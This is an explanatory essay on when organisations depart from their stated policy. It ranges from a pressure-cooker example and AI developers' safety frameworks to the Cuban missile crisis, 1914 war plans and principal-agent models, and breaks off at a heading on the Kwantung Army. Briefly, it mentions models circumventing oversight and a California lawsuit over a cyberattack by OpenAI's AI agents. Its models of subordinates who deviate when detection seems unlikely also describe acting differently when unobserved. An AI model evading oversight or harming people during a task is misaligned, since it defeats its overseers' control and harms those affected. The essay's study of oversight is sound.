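# Departures from stated policy in high-stakes decisions by states, firms and AI developers

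## What counts as a departure from stated policy

An organisation departs from its stated policy when one of its parts does something its leaders have said it will not do, or fails to do something they have said it will do. Political scientists have looked for such departures in armies and foreign ministries, and sociologists in firms and technical agencies, usually after a war scare or an accident revealed one. A more recent subject is companies that build advanced AI systems. Since 2023, several of them have published rules about what they will do before they release a dangerous model, and outsiders want to know whether the companies follow those rules.

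A stated policy is a rule or course of action that an organisation's leadership has declared, either publicly or in binding internal orders. The leadership is whoever has the right to set that policy, such as a president and cabinet or a chief executive and board. A subunit is a part of the organisation that carries out policy, such as a fleet, bureau, trading desk or product team. A deviation is conduct by part of an organisation that conflicts with the stated policy in force at the time.

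Suppose a firm that makes pressure cookers has a board rule, published on its website, that no product ships before a safety review. A large retailer wants the new model by Friday. On Thursday night the review is only half done, but the warehouse manager ships the cookers anyway. The definition requires only that conduct conflict with the rule, so this is a deviation even if every cooker turns out to be safe and the manager honestly thought the review was finished. The safety office, which exists to apply the rule, would also deviate from it by signing the review form without examining the cooker.

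### Five things that resemble a deviation

Small changes to the story make the deviation disappear, though a customer with a burst cooker may not notice any difference.

Suppose the warehouse ships the model only after the safety office has run every test on its list and passed it. The lids later begin to fly off because the list never included the lid valve. The firm followed its policy, but the policy was poor, so the remedy is to improve the list rather than enforce it more strictly.

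Or suppose the rule has a second sentence, which lets the head of safety release repaired units without a fresh review. The warehouse ships repaired cookers on her signature. This is a permitted exception, though someone who knows only the first sentence will think it is a breach. Exceptions can be stretched until the rule has little effect. If she starts signing for new models as "repaired", the firm is deviating from its policy again, and the argument will be about where the exception ends.

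If a firm's policy requires a safety review but leaves the decision to the chief executive, he does not depart from it by shipping a product that the safety office has reviewed and advised against. People outside the firm probably find this case the hardest to accept. They may think him reckless, or think that the board should have given the safety office a veto, but he had the right to decide. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a policy of this kind. Its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and, as OpenAI describes the process, makes recommendations, which the leadership can decline, on whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

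When a policy is changed openly, whether an action departs from it depends on whether the action came before or after the change. Suppose the board meets on Wednesday, drops the review for any product that closely resembles an older one, and publishes the new rule. If the warehouse ships such a product without review on Thursday, it complies with the policy. The same shipment on Tuesday would have been a deviation, even after Wednesday's amendment. The board can fairly be criticised for not taking rules very seriously if it rewrites one just before it first becomes inconvenient, but the warehouse has still done nothing wrong. Fortune (2025) reported an open change of policy at OpenAI. The company had earlier said that it would release no model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it announced that it would consider releasing "high risk" models after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger,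 and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Releasing a high-risk model would have conflicted with the old policy but might comply with the new one.

The remaining case is an act that the leaders privately authorised. The chief executive phones the warehouse manager on Thursday night and tells him to ship and to keep quiet about the call. The lorries leave in breach of the published rule. The firm has misled its customers, and a court might well treat it the same as a firm whose warehouse had acted alone. But here the leaders broke their own rule and the warehouse did what they wanted, so better supervision of warehouses would not help.

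If only the board may waive the rule, a chief executive who waives it on his own is a part of the organisation acting against its policy, so there is still a deviation, but at a higher level. Leaders also seldom give such a clear order. If a chief executive says that he needs those cookers in the shops by Friday and does not want to hear about problems, it is hard to say exactly what he has authorised.

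### Four questions that settle a case

To tell a deviation from its look-alikes, an investigator needs answers to four questions.

1. Which text was in force on the day of the act? This catches open changes of policy, and also the common mistake of holding people to a rule that they had not yet adopted or had already dropped.
2. Who acted? The warehouse, the safety office, the chief executive and the board stand in different relations to the same rule.
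3. What did the leadership know, and what did it want? Ignorance points to a deviation and a secret order points away from one. Leaders who knew and said nothing fall in between, and the longer they say nothing the more their silence looks like permission.
4. What discretion did the text allow? Exceptions belong here, and so does the right to overrule advice.

If the answers show that everyone kept to the text and harm followed all the same, the fault lies in the policy.

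People most readily skip the question of what the leadership wanted, because an act seems to reveal its own purpose. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) thought that most analysts of foreign policy treat a government as one rational actor and look for the goal that would make its act sensible. He offered two other explanations. The act may be the output of large organisations, each following its standard procedures, or the outcome of bargaining among officials who want different things and share the power to decide. He compared the analyst to someone who follows a chess game on a screen and sees only the moves. The viewer assumes at first that a single player is moving the pieces according to a plan. After several games, he might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations is moving them, each by a fixed routine, or that several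 players are bargaining over every move. Allison granted that the single-actor view is a productive shorthand. But it leaves no room for deviations, because it would take the fact that the cookers shipped as proof that the firm wanted to ship them.

### The stated policies of AI developers

An AI developer's counterpart to the cooker firm's rule is its safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The developer sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability that trigger further safeguards or a halt when a model reaches them. Unlike "no product ships before a review", this rule is conditional, so someone has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

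The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The definitions of the levels differ by field. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a Critical model as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

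Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, takes a similar approach to different subjects. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models at that level, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises to maintain or improve protections that include automatic filters against misuse, controls on who may bypass the filters, and rewards for outsiders who find ways round them. Another threshold is met if a model could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace for reasons plausibly related to automated research.

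Only some of the statements in these documents are rules that can be broken. Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans alongside recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. The policy also requires a "roadmap" of safety goals, described as "not hard commitments". Missing a roadmap goal is therefore not a deviation, but failing to report on the roadmap would be. Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports that describe the protections in place, and it undertakes either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes and deviations. A temporary lapse can therefore fall within the policy if the company reports it, but would breach the policy if the company neither tracked nor reported it.

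It can also be unclear whether a rule about shipping covers use inside the firm. If the cooker firm's staff canteen tried the new model, people would be standing next to a cooker that had not "shipped". AI developers distinguish between external and internal deployment. External deployment is access to a model for anyone outside the company, from a few partners to the general public. Internal deployment is use by the company's own staff and systems, often before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, practical work by employees, and release to people and organisations more broadly. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

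The safeguards a framework requires can vary with the stage of deployment. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that, under the 2025 text, a model rated High in cybersecurity requires safeguards against misuse by customers when it is deployed externally. It says large-scale internal deployment "probably" requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning model conduct the developer did not intend. If a careful reader cannot be sure what the rule requires inside the company, a product team could break it without noticing, or an outsider could accuse the team of breaking a rule that never applied.

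### What outsiders can find out

With some effort, an outsider can usually find out which text was in force. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of its policy's versions with their effective dates and, for most revisions, a marked-up copy showing the changes. The July 2026 version is the ninth since September 2023, and the company commits to sharing each new version on or before the day it takes effect. This is harder at OpenAI, which has two texts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties, including those under SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Since January 2026, that act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it explained that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its handling of the most serious risks, including practices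 that go beyond the law.

The two documents differ in scope. The governance framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. For European purposes, it is a public summary of a fuller document. OpenAI allows itself 30 days after a material update to publish the changes and reasons, so an outsider could be reading a superseded text for a few weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic also deals with some legal requirements in separate compliance documents. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin calls its compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anyone who alleges a departure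 from policy at either company therefore has to specify which document they mean.

Outsiders can learn little beyond the text of a policy. The frameworks name the offices responsible for decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final determination on risk and deployment. The board and an oversight trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose. Outsiders therefore know who should have made a decision, but companies do not publish the meeting records and messages that would show who made it and what they knew at the time. If an employee reports a suspected breach, Anthropic commits to investigating and to updating its board every quarter, but it does not have to notify the public even when the report proves true and the safety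 risk is material. Its public Risk Reports may omit trade secrets and other sensitive material, although the company commits to disclosing that each omission exists.

Even investigators working inside the company face limits on what they can publish. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, is to place a team of six there for four months. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. These terms may be better than outsiders have had before at OpenAI, but they restrict the use of conversations with employees, where one would expect to learn what the leaders had wanted.

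Outsiders can partly check the use of discretion, because they can read the words that grant it. OpenAI's governance framework makes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic's policy assigns judgement calls about its meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Both leave wide room for judgement, but to tell whether a particular decision stayed within it, a reader would need the evidence the deciders had.

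Companies sometimes report their own departures. In 2024 Anthropic listed a few instances in which it had not met the letter of its policy, including a round of tests it finished three days late. Such lists are useful, but the company decides what goes on them. A lawsuit may reveal more. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged its facts "based on information and belief", the usual wording when a plaintiff lacks first-hand knowledge. The attorney general said a lack of transparency limited what he could say about the extent of the alleged violations, while OpenAI, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), pointed to the detailed technical and independent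 reports it had published. If the case goes forward, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents.

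## Routines that run on after the leader's intention has changed

People can depart from their leaders' policy by continuing to do what they have rehearsed after the leaders have come to want something else. Allison built his organisational process model of government on this possibility. The model expands on the suggestion in his chess analogy that fixed routines may be moving the pieces.

### How the model works

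A few leaders cannot do all of a government's work, so they divide it among organisations. In the United States, the State Department handles diplomacy, the Defense Department handles military security and the CIA handles intelligence. Each organisation sees its own part of a problem, hires and promotes people who care about that part, and works on it largely alone.

The hundreds of people in an organisation need standard operating procedures to act together. These are rehearsed routines that a subunit follows when a familiar type of situation arises. Allison compares them to plays in American football. If each of the eleven players did what he thought best, or waited for personal instructions, the team could not coordinate. Instead, they run a play they have practised, and the quarterback only has to call it.

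Allison uses the word "programme" for a set of procedures for a task such as fighting an enemy unit or building a military base. An organisation has only a few programmes, and a crisis seldom leaves time to write and rehearse a new one. Leaders therefore choose among options that their organisations prepared earlier, usually for a different situation. The routine then determines most of the details of what happens. Leaders can make small changes and combine the work of different organisations, but Allison thinks they can disturb an organisation much more easily than they can control it.

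In October 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers wanted a "surgical" air strike on only the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Air Force, which already had plans for dealing with Fidel Castro's government, proposed up to 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots, airports and the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. Its planners had ruled out a small strike because they classed the missiles as "mobile". In the second week of the crisis, after Kennedy had chosen a blockade instead, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days.

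Allison's main prediction is that an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today. He illustrates it with Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941, the commander of the American Pacific Fleet had received a formal war warning and reports that Japanese embassies were under orders to burn their codes. These warnings might have prompted him to move the fleet out of harbour and put up air patrols, but the Navy carried on as it had the day before.

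Most of the time this continuity suits the leaders, so the model does not predict constant deviation. Allison expects trouble when a task requires several organisations to act together with great precision, is unlike anything they have practised, or cuts across an organisation's existing goals. The third condition involves motives, and subunits that resist on purpose need a separate explanation. Unfamiliarity is enough to explain what happened in the Philippines in 1941. After the war warning in late November, General MacArthur ordered the heavy bombers there to a safer airfield. The move was still incomplete when the Japanese attacked. The Army had kept reinforcing the island, which was what it knew how to do. This was strictly a deviation, though nobody seems to have been defying MacArthur.

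### The missile crisis of October 1962

Allison applied his model to the Cuban missile crisis, first in the 1968 paper and then in a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971). In a survey of writing on the crisis, Morgan (2023) calls the book a "blockbuster". The outline below draws on Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, and on the Navy's own report, *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962* (Navy Department Library).

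- 14 October: an American U-2 spy plane photographs Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy sees the pictures on 16 October.
- 16 to 21 October: Kennedy and a committee of advisers, the ExCom, weigh an air strike against a naval blockade. They choose the blockade and call it a "quarantine", because other states could take a blockade for an act of war.
- 22 October: Kennedy announces the quarantine in an evening broadcast.
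- 24 October: the quarantine takes effect at 10 a.m. Soviet cargo ships on their way to Cuba stop.
- 26 October: the Navy boards its first ship, the *Marcula*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter.
- 27 October: the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offers to take his missiles out of Cuba if the United States takes its Jupiter missiles out of Turkey, as the Navy Department Library recounts.
- 28 October: Khrushchev agrees to withdraw. In public Kennedy ends the quarantine in return and promises not to invade Cuba. In private, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1987), he also removes the missiles from Turkey.

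Many books, including the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, describe Soviet ships turning back at the last moment in front of American warships during the Cuban missile crisis. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, treats this as a claim rather than an established fact.

### The Navy and its blockade

Allison's best-known scene takes place in Flag Plot, the Navy's operations room, on 24 October. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was worried about how the Navy would carry out the first interception. He asked Admiral George Anderson, the Chief of Naval Operations, which ship would make it, whether there were Russian speakers on board and how the Navy would deal with submarines. Then he asked what Anderson would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. Anderson waved the manual of Navy regulations at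 him and shouted that it was all in there. McNamara replied that he didn't give a damn what John Paul Jones, the Navy's War of Independence hero, would have done. Anderson ended the meeting by suggesting that McNamara go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

The Navy's report makes this story more believable. McNamara spent 45 minutes in Anderson's office on the night of 22 October, went to Flag Plot for a briefing the next morning, and asked that evening which ships the Navy would intercept first. Anderson sent him the plan in a memorandum, adding that from then on he did not intend to interfere with the commanders at sea unless new intelligence arrived. Anderson was therefore leaving the details to his subordinates just when McNamara wanted to know them. The two men disagreed about who should decide such things, but Anderson broke no order by disagreeing. McNamara was trying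 to find out what the routine was before it produced something he did not want.

Allison's more serious charge is that the Navy did not move its interception line when the president told it to. On 23 October the British ambassador suggested to Kennedy that the Navy stop ships nearer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think. According to the published accounts, Kennedy agreed at once and overrode the Navy's protests. Allison doubted this and worked backwards from the public record. A party from the destroyer *John R. Pierce* boarded the freighter *Marcula* 180 miles north-east of Nassau at 7:50 a.m. on 26 October, and the Navy had been trailing the *Marcula* since about 10:30 the night before. He calculated from this that the *Pierce* must have been on the Navy's original line, an arc 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. He also found that a Soviet tanker had reached Havana on 26 October.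 It could not have been the tanker that the Navy officially met first, on 25 October, because no tanker could get from the line to Havana in a day. He inferred that the Navy had stayed where it was and that Kennedy had let a ship or two through to compensate.

Allison seems to have been right about where the *Pierce* was. The Navy's report puts the line of 24 October beyond the range of Soviet bombers in Cuba, on an arc 500 miles from Cape Maisí at the island's eastern end. It lists stations for twelve destroyers, and the *Pierce*'s station is on that arc.

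But it is much less clear what Kennedy had ordered. According to Allison's 1968 paper, the Navy chose the 500-mile distance and the president wanted the line closer. According to *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), by the political scientist Stephen Krasner, Kennedy ordered the Navy to pull the line in from 800 miles to 500. If Krasner's figures are correct, the destroyers were where the president wanted them. Krasner also explains the first Soviet ship's passage more simply, saying that Kennedy gave a direct order to let it through so that Khrushchev would have more time.

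Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, sensibly asks for two kinds of evidence to show that forces at the scene had departed from their leaders' strategy. The first is evidence of a cause, such as an ambiguous order or a breakdown in communications. The second is evidence that the commanders decided something different from what the political leaders would have decided. With two incompatible versions of the order in circulation, the position of the ships cannot provide the second kind of evidence, so the Navy's disobedience is unproven.

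### The Soviet sites and the American Jupiters

Allison's book also applied the model to the Soviet side. The Soviet Union took great care to ship its missiles to Cuba in secret, but its troops then built the sites in the open, in a pattern that American analysts knew from photographs of the Soviet Union. Allison attributed this to construction crews building what they always built. A U-2 had photographed anti-aircraft missile sites in western Cuba on 5 September, and Colonel Wright, an American intelligence officer, noticed that they formed the same trapezoid that the Soviets used at home to protect strategic missiles. The familiar layout, whether or not it came from habit, helped lead analysts to suspect the right area before they had a picture of any strategic missile there.

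Later evidence supports the view that the Soviet leadership wanted secrecy. In a history of the decision published by the Navy Department Library, Khrushchev's colleague Anastas Mikoyan objects that the deployment could not be kept secret, and Khrushchev answers that he will ask the military whether it is possible. Khrushchev therefore wanted the deployment concealed, at least until the missiles were ready, but it was not concealed on the ground.

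It is harder to show that routine was the reason. The political scientists Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, find Allison's explanation interesting but point out that the Soviets may have had sound engineering reasons for the layout. Haste alone might also explain the lack of camouflage, since a crew racing to finish a missile site before anyone sees it could easily decide to leave camouflage until later.

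The story of the Jupiter missiles would be the best example if it were true. According to Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* and other early accounts, including Allison's, the president had ordered the missiles out of Turkey well before the crisis, the bureaucracy neglected the order, and in October he was annoyed to find them still there for Khrushchev to bargain over.

The documents from before the crisis contain something weaker than an order to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In National Security Action Memorandum 181, of 23 August 1962, Kennedy asked the Defense Department what action could be taken to get them out. He probably wanted the missiles gone, but he had not yet decided to remove them. Officials who were still looking for an answer in October had not disobeyed him. The missiles did leave after he committed himself to removing them, which is some evidence that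 they had stayed until then because he had not made a decision.

### The Vandenberg launch

A much better example came to light only in 1993, when the political scientist Scott Sagan published *The Limits of Safety*. Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was the test site for American intercontinental missiles. When the armed forces went on higher alert at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, an Atlas missile was ready for a test flight there later that week. Crews from Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's long-range bombers and missiles, fitted nuclear warheads to nine other missiles around it and aimed them at the Soviet bloc, but left the test missile as it was. At 4 a.m. on 26 October they launched it over the Pacific on schedule, without any further order from Washington, according to the passage from Sagan quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear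 Weapons* (2010).

The missile was unarmed, but a distant observer would have had trouble knowing that. They would have seen an intercontinental missile leave a base that had just been armed for nuclear war. Nobody knows whether Soviet intelligence noticed the launch. If it had, a flight that served no purpose in the crisis might have had very bad results.

In *How Vandenberg Became a ‘One-Stop Shop for Peace Activists’*, Sagan told Bowlus that he had learned no one in Washington had known about the launch. There was no investigation afterwards and nothing changed. The launch was not secret, since a local newspaper carried the Air Force's short announcement of a "routine training" launch the next day.

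Sagan said of the launch, "This was mindlessness." His explanation relies only on undisputed facts. The launch already had approval and a date, so it would go ahead unless somebody intervened, and nobody was responsible for intervening. Some people have instead read the launch as a deliberate provocation. Several generals of the time wanted to attack Cuba and said so, which gives that reading some plausibility. In the *Arms Control Wonk* article, Michael Krepon leaves open the possibility that the base commander wanted to send Moscow a message. But nobody ever claimed credit for the launch, and it would be odd to make a threat that even one's own government did not know about.

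Whether the launch was a deviation depends on what orders were in force. Strategic Air Command reported that it had cancelled training exercises during the crisis. If the cancellation covered test flights, the crew at Vandenberg violated it. If it did not, everyone at the base followed the rules, and leaders made the mistake of not asking what else was scheduled to launch that week. In either case, the launch worked against what Kennedy was trying to do. Officials later did take scheduled tests into account, postponing a Vandenberg test flight in 2013 because of tension with North Korea and another in 2022 because of tension with Russia.

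Other alarming episodes in the same two weeks, such as the U-2 that strayed over Siberia and the Navy's pursuit of Soviet submarines, are a separate issue because the men at the scene were using authority they already had.

### War plans in July 1914

Allison's other main example is the start of the First World War. To mobilise, a European army of 1914 had to call up its reservists and move them to the frontier by train, on timetables that staff officers had spent years preparing. Allison writes that Tsar Nicholas II of Russia could choose only full mobilisation or none. The tsar might have liked to threaten Austria-Hungary without also threatening Germany, but his army had no routine for doing so. Allison argues that if the tsar had understood what full mobilisation would set off, he would have known that he was choosing war.

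Germany's war plan made the 1914 crisis worse. As Van Evera (1984) describes it, the Schlieffen Plan called for rapid and decisive attacks on Belgium, France and Russia, so the German generals could not let Russia mobilise and wait to see what happened. A Balkan quarrel became a war in Belgium partly because the plan was to send German troops there by rail.

The events of the last few days fit this account only in part. On 29 July Nicholas approved full mobilisation, then cancelled it the same evening and ordered a partial one against Austria-Hungary. The next day his ministers and generals persuaded him to return to full mobilisation, arguing that a partial call-up would throw the larger plan into confusion. The plan certainly narrowed his choice, but he changed the order twice in about a day and the army obeyed each time, so the process does not look unstoppable. On 1 August an apparent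 offer from London led the German emperor to think briefly that Britain and France might stay out, and he asked for the whole army to go east instead. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, answered that one could not improvise the deployment of a million men. The offer turned out that night to be a misunderstanding, so nobody found out whether Moltke was right.

Jack Levy and the historian William Mulligan (2021) ask why war came in 1914 and not in one of the earlier crises. The great powers also had detailed mobilisation plans during the Balkan crises before 1914, but those crises did not lead to a general war. The plans may have been necessary for the war in 1914, but something else must have differed that year. The explanations they cite include alliances, arms races and the antagonism between Britain and Germany.

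Van Evera traces the Schlieffen Plan to assumptions about the advantages of attacking first and fast. The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan* finds many causes of Germany's decision for war, including the General Staff's pessimism about winning a later war, its optimism about winning an immediate one, and the incoherence of German planning. On this view, a war plan is a choice that some people made earlier and others then had to accept.

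The evidence best supports the reading that the plans shortened the time for diplomacy and removed options the leaders might have preferred, but that the leaders still made the decisions. On this reading, 1914 is a different kind of case from Vandenberg. The armies mostly carried out the orders they received, so there was little deviation, but the routines limited the orders that anyone could usefully give.

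### What the critics object to

Krasner objects that Allison wrongly makes presidents look helpless. A president appoints the heads of the departments, decides whose advice he hears, influences departmental budgets and can move tasks from one organisation to another. If a routine prevails, Krasner argues, that is because the president was not paying attention, and what a president pays attention to reflects his values. Routine cannot explain sudden changes of course, such as President Nixon's visit to China. Krasner also thinks that Allison's model is politically dangerous, because leaders who can blame the bureaucracy need not answer to voters for what it does.

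Krasner disputes details of Allison's account of the Cuban missile crisis. Ten days passed between the decision to send a U-2 over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles, and Allison blamed the delay largely on a squabble between the CIA and the Air Force over who would fly the plane. Krasner attributes five of those days to the squabble and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather. He also doubts that the Air Force's mistake about "mobile" missiles was decisive. Kennedy did not want to launch a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor, and he had good reason to discount military estimates after the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

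Krasner does concede most of Allison's argument about how decisions are carried out, and he calls those passages of Allison's book the most chilling. Kennedy spent nearly all his time on the Cuban missile crisis and followed details that a president would normally leave to others, yet he still had great difficulty controlling events. He could usually change what he knew about. For instance, he had a spy ship near Cuba moved further out to sea, and he overrode the ExCom's decision to attack an anti-aircraft base. But a president cannot stop a test launch that nobody has told him about. Krasner's argument is therefore strong for decisions that reach the leader and much weaker for those that don't.

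Bendor and Hammond go after the logic. Allison reasons that people in organisations follow simple rules and that their behaviour will therefore be simple and predictable. The second part does not follow from the first. Chess has six kinds of piece, each with a few permitted moves, and no one will ever exhaust the games that they make possible. Even one short formula can be enough. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and work out the next one by the rule

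next x = 3.7 × x × (1 − x).

Starting from 0.4, this gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913 and so on, without ever settling down. The rule involves no chance, but someone who saw only the numbers would probably take them for random.

Their next example is closer to office life. Suppose an official has two remedies for a problem. One works with probability p and the other, which is worse, with probability q. Each time a remedy works she becomes a little more inclined to use it again, and each time it fails a little less. In the long run she will use the better remedy in a share of cases equal to

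(1 − q) / [(1 − p) + (1 − q)].

If one remedy works 80 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, the official following the simple rule picks the better one in about 71 per cent of cases. Someone who calculated perfectly would pick it every time, so the simple rule produces more complicated behaviour than perfect calculation would.

Bendor and Hammond use these rules to argue that an organisation that follows routines will not necessarily do tomorrow what it did today. They do not claim that any real agency uses these particular rules. A disaster relief agency may follow its drill exactly, but what it does tomorrow will still depend on whether there is a flood. Similarly, the Navy drew on its routines to enforce the blockade on 24 October 1962, although there had been no blockade a week earlier.

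Bendor and Hammond also find it hard to say what Allison is assuming. In some passages his organisations seem to share a goal but fail to coordinate, and in others they are fighting one another, which would lead to different predictions. They also think he judges routines against the wrong standard. An organisation with a rulebook looks clumsy compared with a perfectly rational individual, but rather impressive compared with real people, who can attend to only one thing at a time. In an organisation, several people can work on different parts of a problem at once, or several teams can attempt the same part. If three teams work independently and each has an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.5)³, or 87.5 per cent. Bendor and Hammond ask how the United States could have run a blockade in 1962 if it had had to invent every procedure on the spot.

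They largely leave the historical evidence aside. David Welch took it up in *International Security*, in another 1992 article that Hoyt (2000) lists with theirs among the high-profile critiques of this approach. He objects that the evidence is thinner than Allison claimed, which is fair for the cases above. The order to remove the Jupiters appears to have been only a question, and the story of the Navy's line depends on which distance one accepts. The Soviet sites may well be the result of a routine, but haste could also explain them.

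The examples of the bombers in the Philippines and the Atlas at Vandenberg withstand scrutiny better, and they support a more modest claim than Allison's. Leaders can generally stop a routine if they know about it and have time. The dangerous routines are those they have forgotten or never heard of, because these continue without any further decision, and the people running them may have no reason to think anyone would want them to stop.

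## Subunits with aims of their own

The crew at Vandenberg gained nothing by launching their missile on schedule. Other people depart from their leaders' policy because they want something, perhaps a promotion, less work or a different policy. Economists and political scientists have two main explanations. One is that a little of the leaders' intention is lost at each level of a hierarchy. The other is that subordinates weigh what they would gain by departing from policy against what would happen if their leaders found out.

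### Control loss

In the 1960s the economists Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs described how an order changes as officials pass it down. Each official turns a general instruction into a more specific one, based partly on what he understood and partly on what he would prefer. Control loss is the part of the leadership's intention that disappears along the way.

The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this idea to explain why firms do not grow for ever. Suppose that an organisation has n levels, and that each level below the top carries out a share a of what the level above tells it to do. The share of the original intention that reaches the bottom is then

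a^(n − 1).

With six levels and a = 0.9, this is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. About two-fifths of what the leaders wanted is lost, even though nobody in the chain ignored more than a tenth of his instructions. For 90 per cent to reach the bottom, each level would have to carry out about 98 per cent of its instructions. A larger firm needs more levels, so at some point the extra control loss outweighs what the extra staff bring in.

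The formula is a useful warning about long chains of command, but it treats every error as a loss, when errors can cancel. If one official weakens an order by a tenth and a keener one below him strengthens it by a tenth, the result is 0.9 × 1.1, or 99 per cent of the original. Leaders can also skip levels. If the head of the six-level organisation speaks directly to the fifth level, the order is passed on only twice and 81 per cent of it arrives. McNamara was trying something similar when he went to Flag Plot to ask about the blockade himself. The formula also doesn't fit policies that cannot be partly followed. The warehouse in the cooker firm either waits for the safety review or ships without it.

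Deliberate resistance is a more serious omission. A unit that carries out nine orders in full and refuses the tenth also has an average of 0.9, but it chooses which order to refuse, and that may be the one its leaders cared about most. Resistance also needs only a single level of hierarchy.

### Gain, detection and penalty

In *Armed Servants*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2003) uses economists' terms to describe civilian leaders as principals, who want a job done, and the armed forces as their agents, who do it for them. The leaders decide how closely to monitor the officers. According to a summary of the theory in the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, they are likely to monitor less closely when monitoring costs more. The officers then decide whether to "work", which means doing the job as the leaders want it done, or to "shirk". Even an officer who spends eighteen hours a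 day on an operation is shirking if the president has forbidden it. Officers choose based on how likely they think they are to be caught shirking and what punishment they expect.

One can write this as a condition. A subunit deviates when

g > p × s,

where g is what it gains from the deviation, p is the chance that the leadership detects it, and s is the penalty if that happens.

Suppose the warehouse manager in the cooker firm earns a bonus of £3,000 if the new model reaches the retailer by Friday. The safety office checks one shipment in five, so p is 0.2. If it catches him shipping before the review, he loses his job, which would cost him £20,000. The expected penalty is 0.2 × £20,000, or £4,000, which is more than the bonus, so he waits. Then a cooker bursts in another town, and half the safety office goes to investigate. The rest can check only one shipment in ten, so the expected penalty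 falls to £2,000 and he ships. He would also ship if the office still checked one in five but a worried sales director raised the bonus to £5,000. Both changes can happen at once in a crisis, when leaders concentrate on one problem and neglect others while people on the spot see more to win or lose.

The manager in this example is more calculating than most people, but g need not be money. It can include anything he values, such as saving his leaders from what he believes is a mistake. And p is the chance of detection as he sees it, so if he knows that inspectors come on Tuesdays, he can ship on Wednesdays. The economists Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed that control loss may limit the size of a firm if employees know when their supervisors are watching, but that the height of the hierarchy sets no such limit if they cannot tell.

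In theory, leaders could save money by checking rarely and punishing harshly. A penalty of £200,000 with a 2 per cent chance of detection has the same expected cost as the £20,000 penalty with a 20 per cent chance. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* traces this argument to the economist Gary Becker and considers how well it describes how employers treat dishonest staff. One difficulty is that leaders may not impose a harsh penalty when the time comes. The US Air Force did remove General John Lavelle in 1972 over bombing raids in Vietnam that it considered unauthorised. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two American generals whom they consider clearly insubordinate. Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. Colin Powell helped to defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve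 openly, and kept his post. An officer who expects to be treated like Powell has little reason to fear the penalties in the rulebook.

### The Kwantung Army in Manchuria

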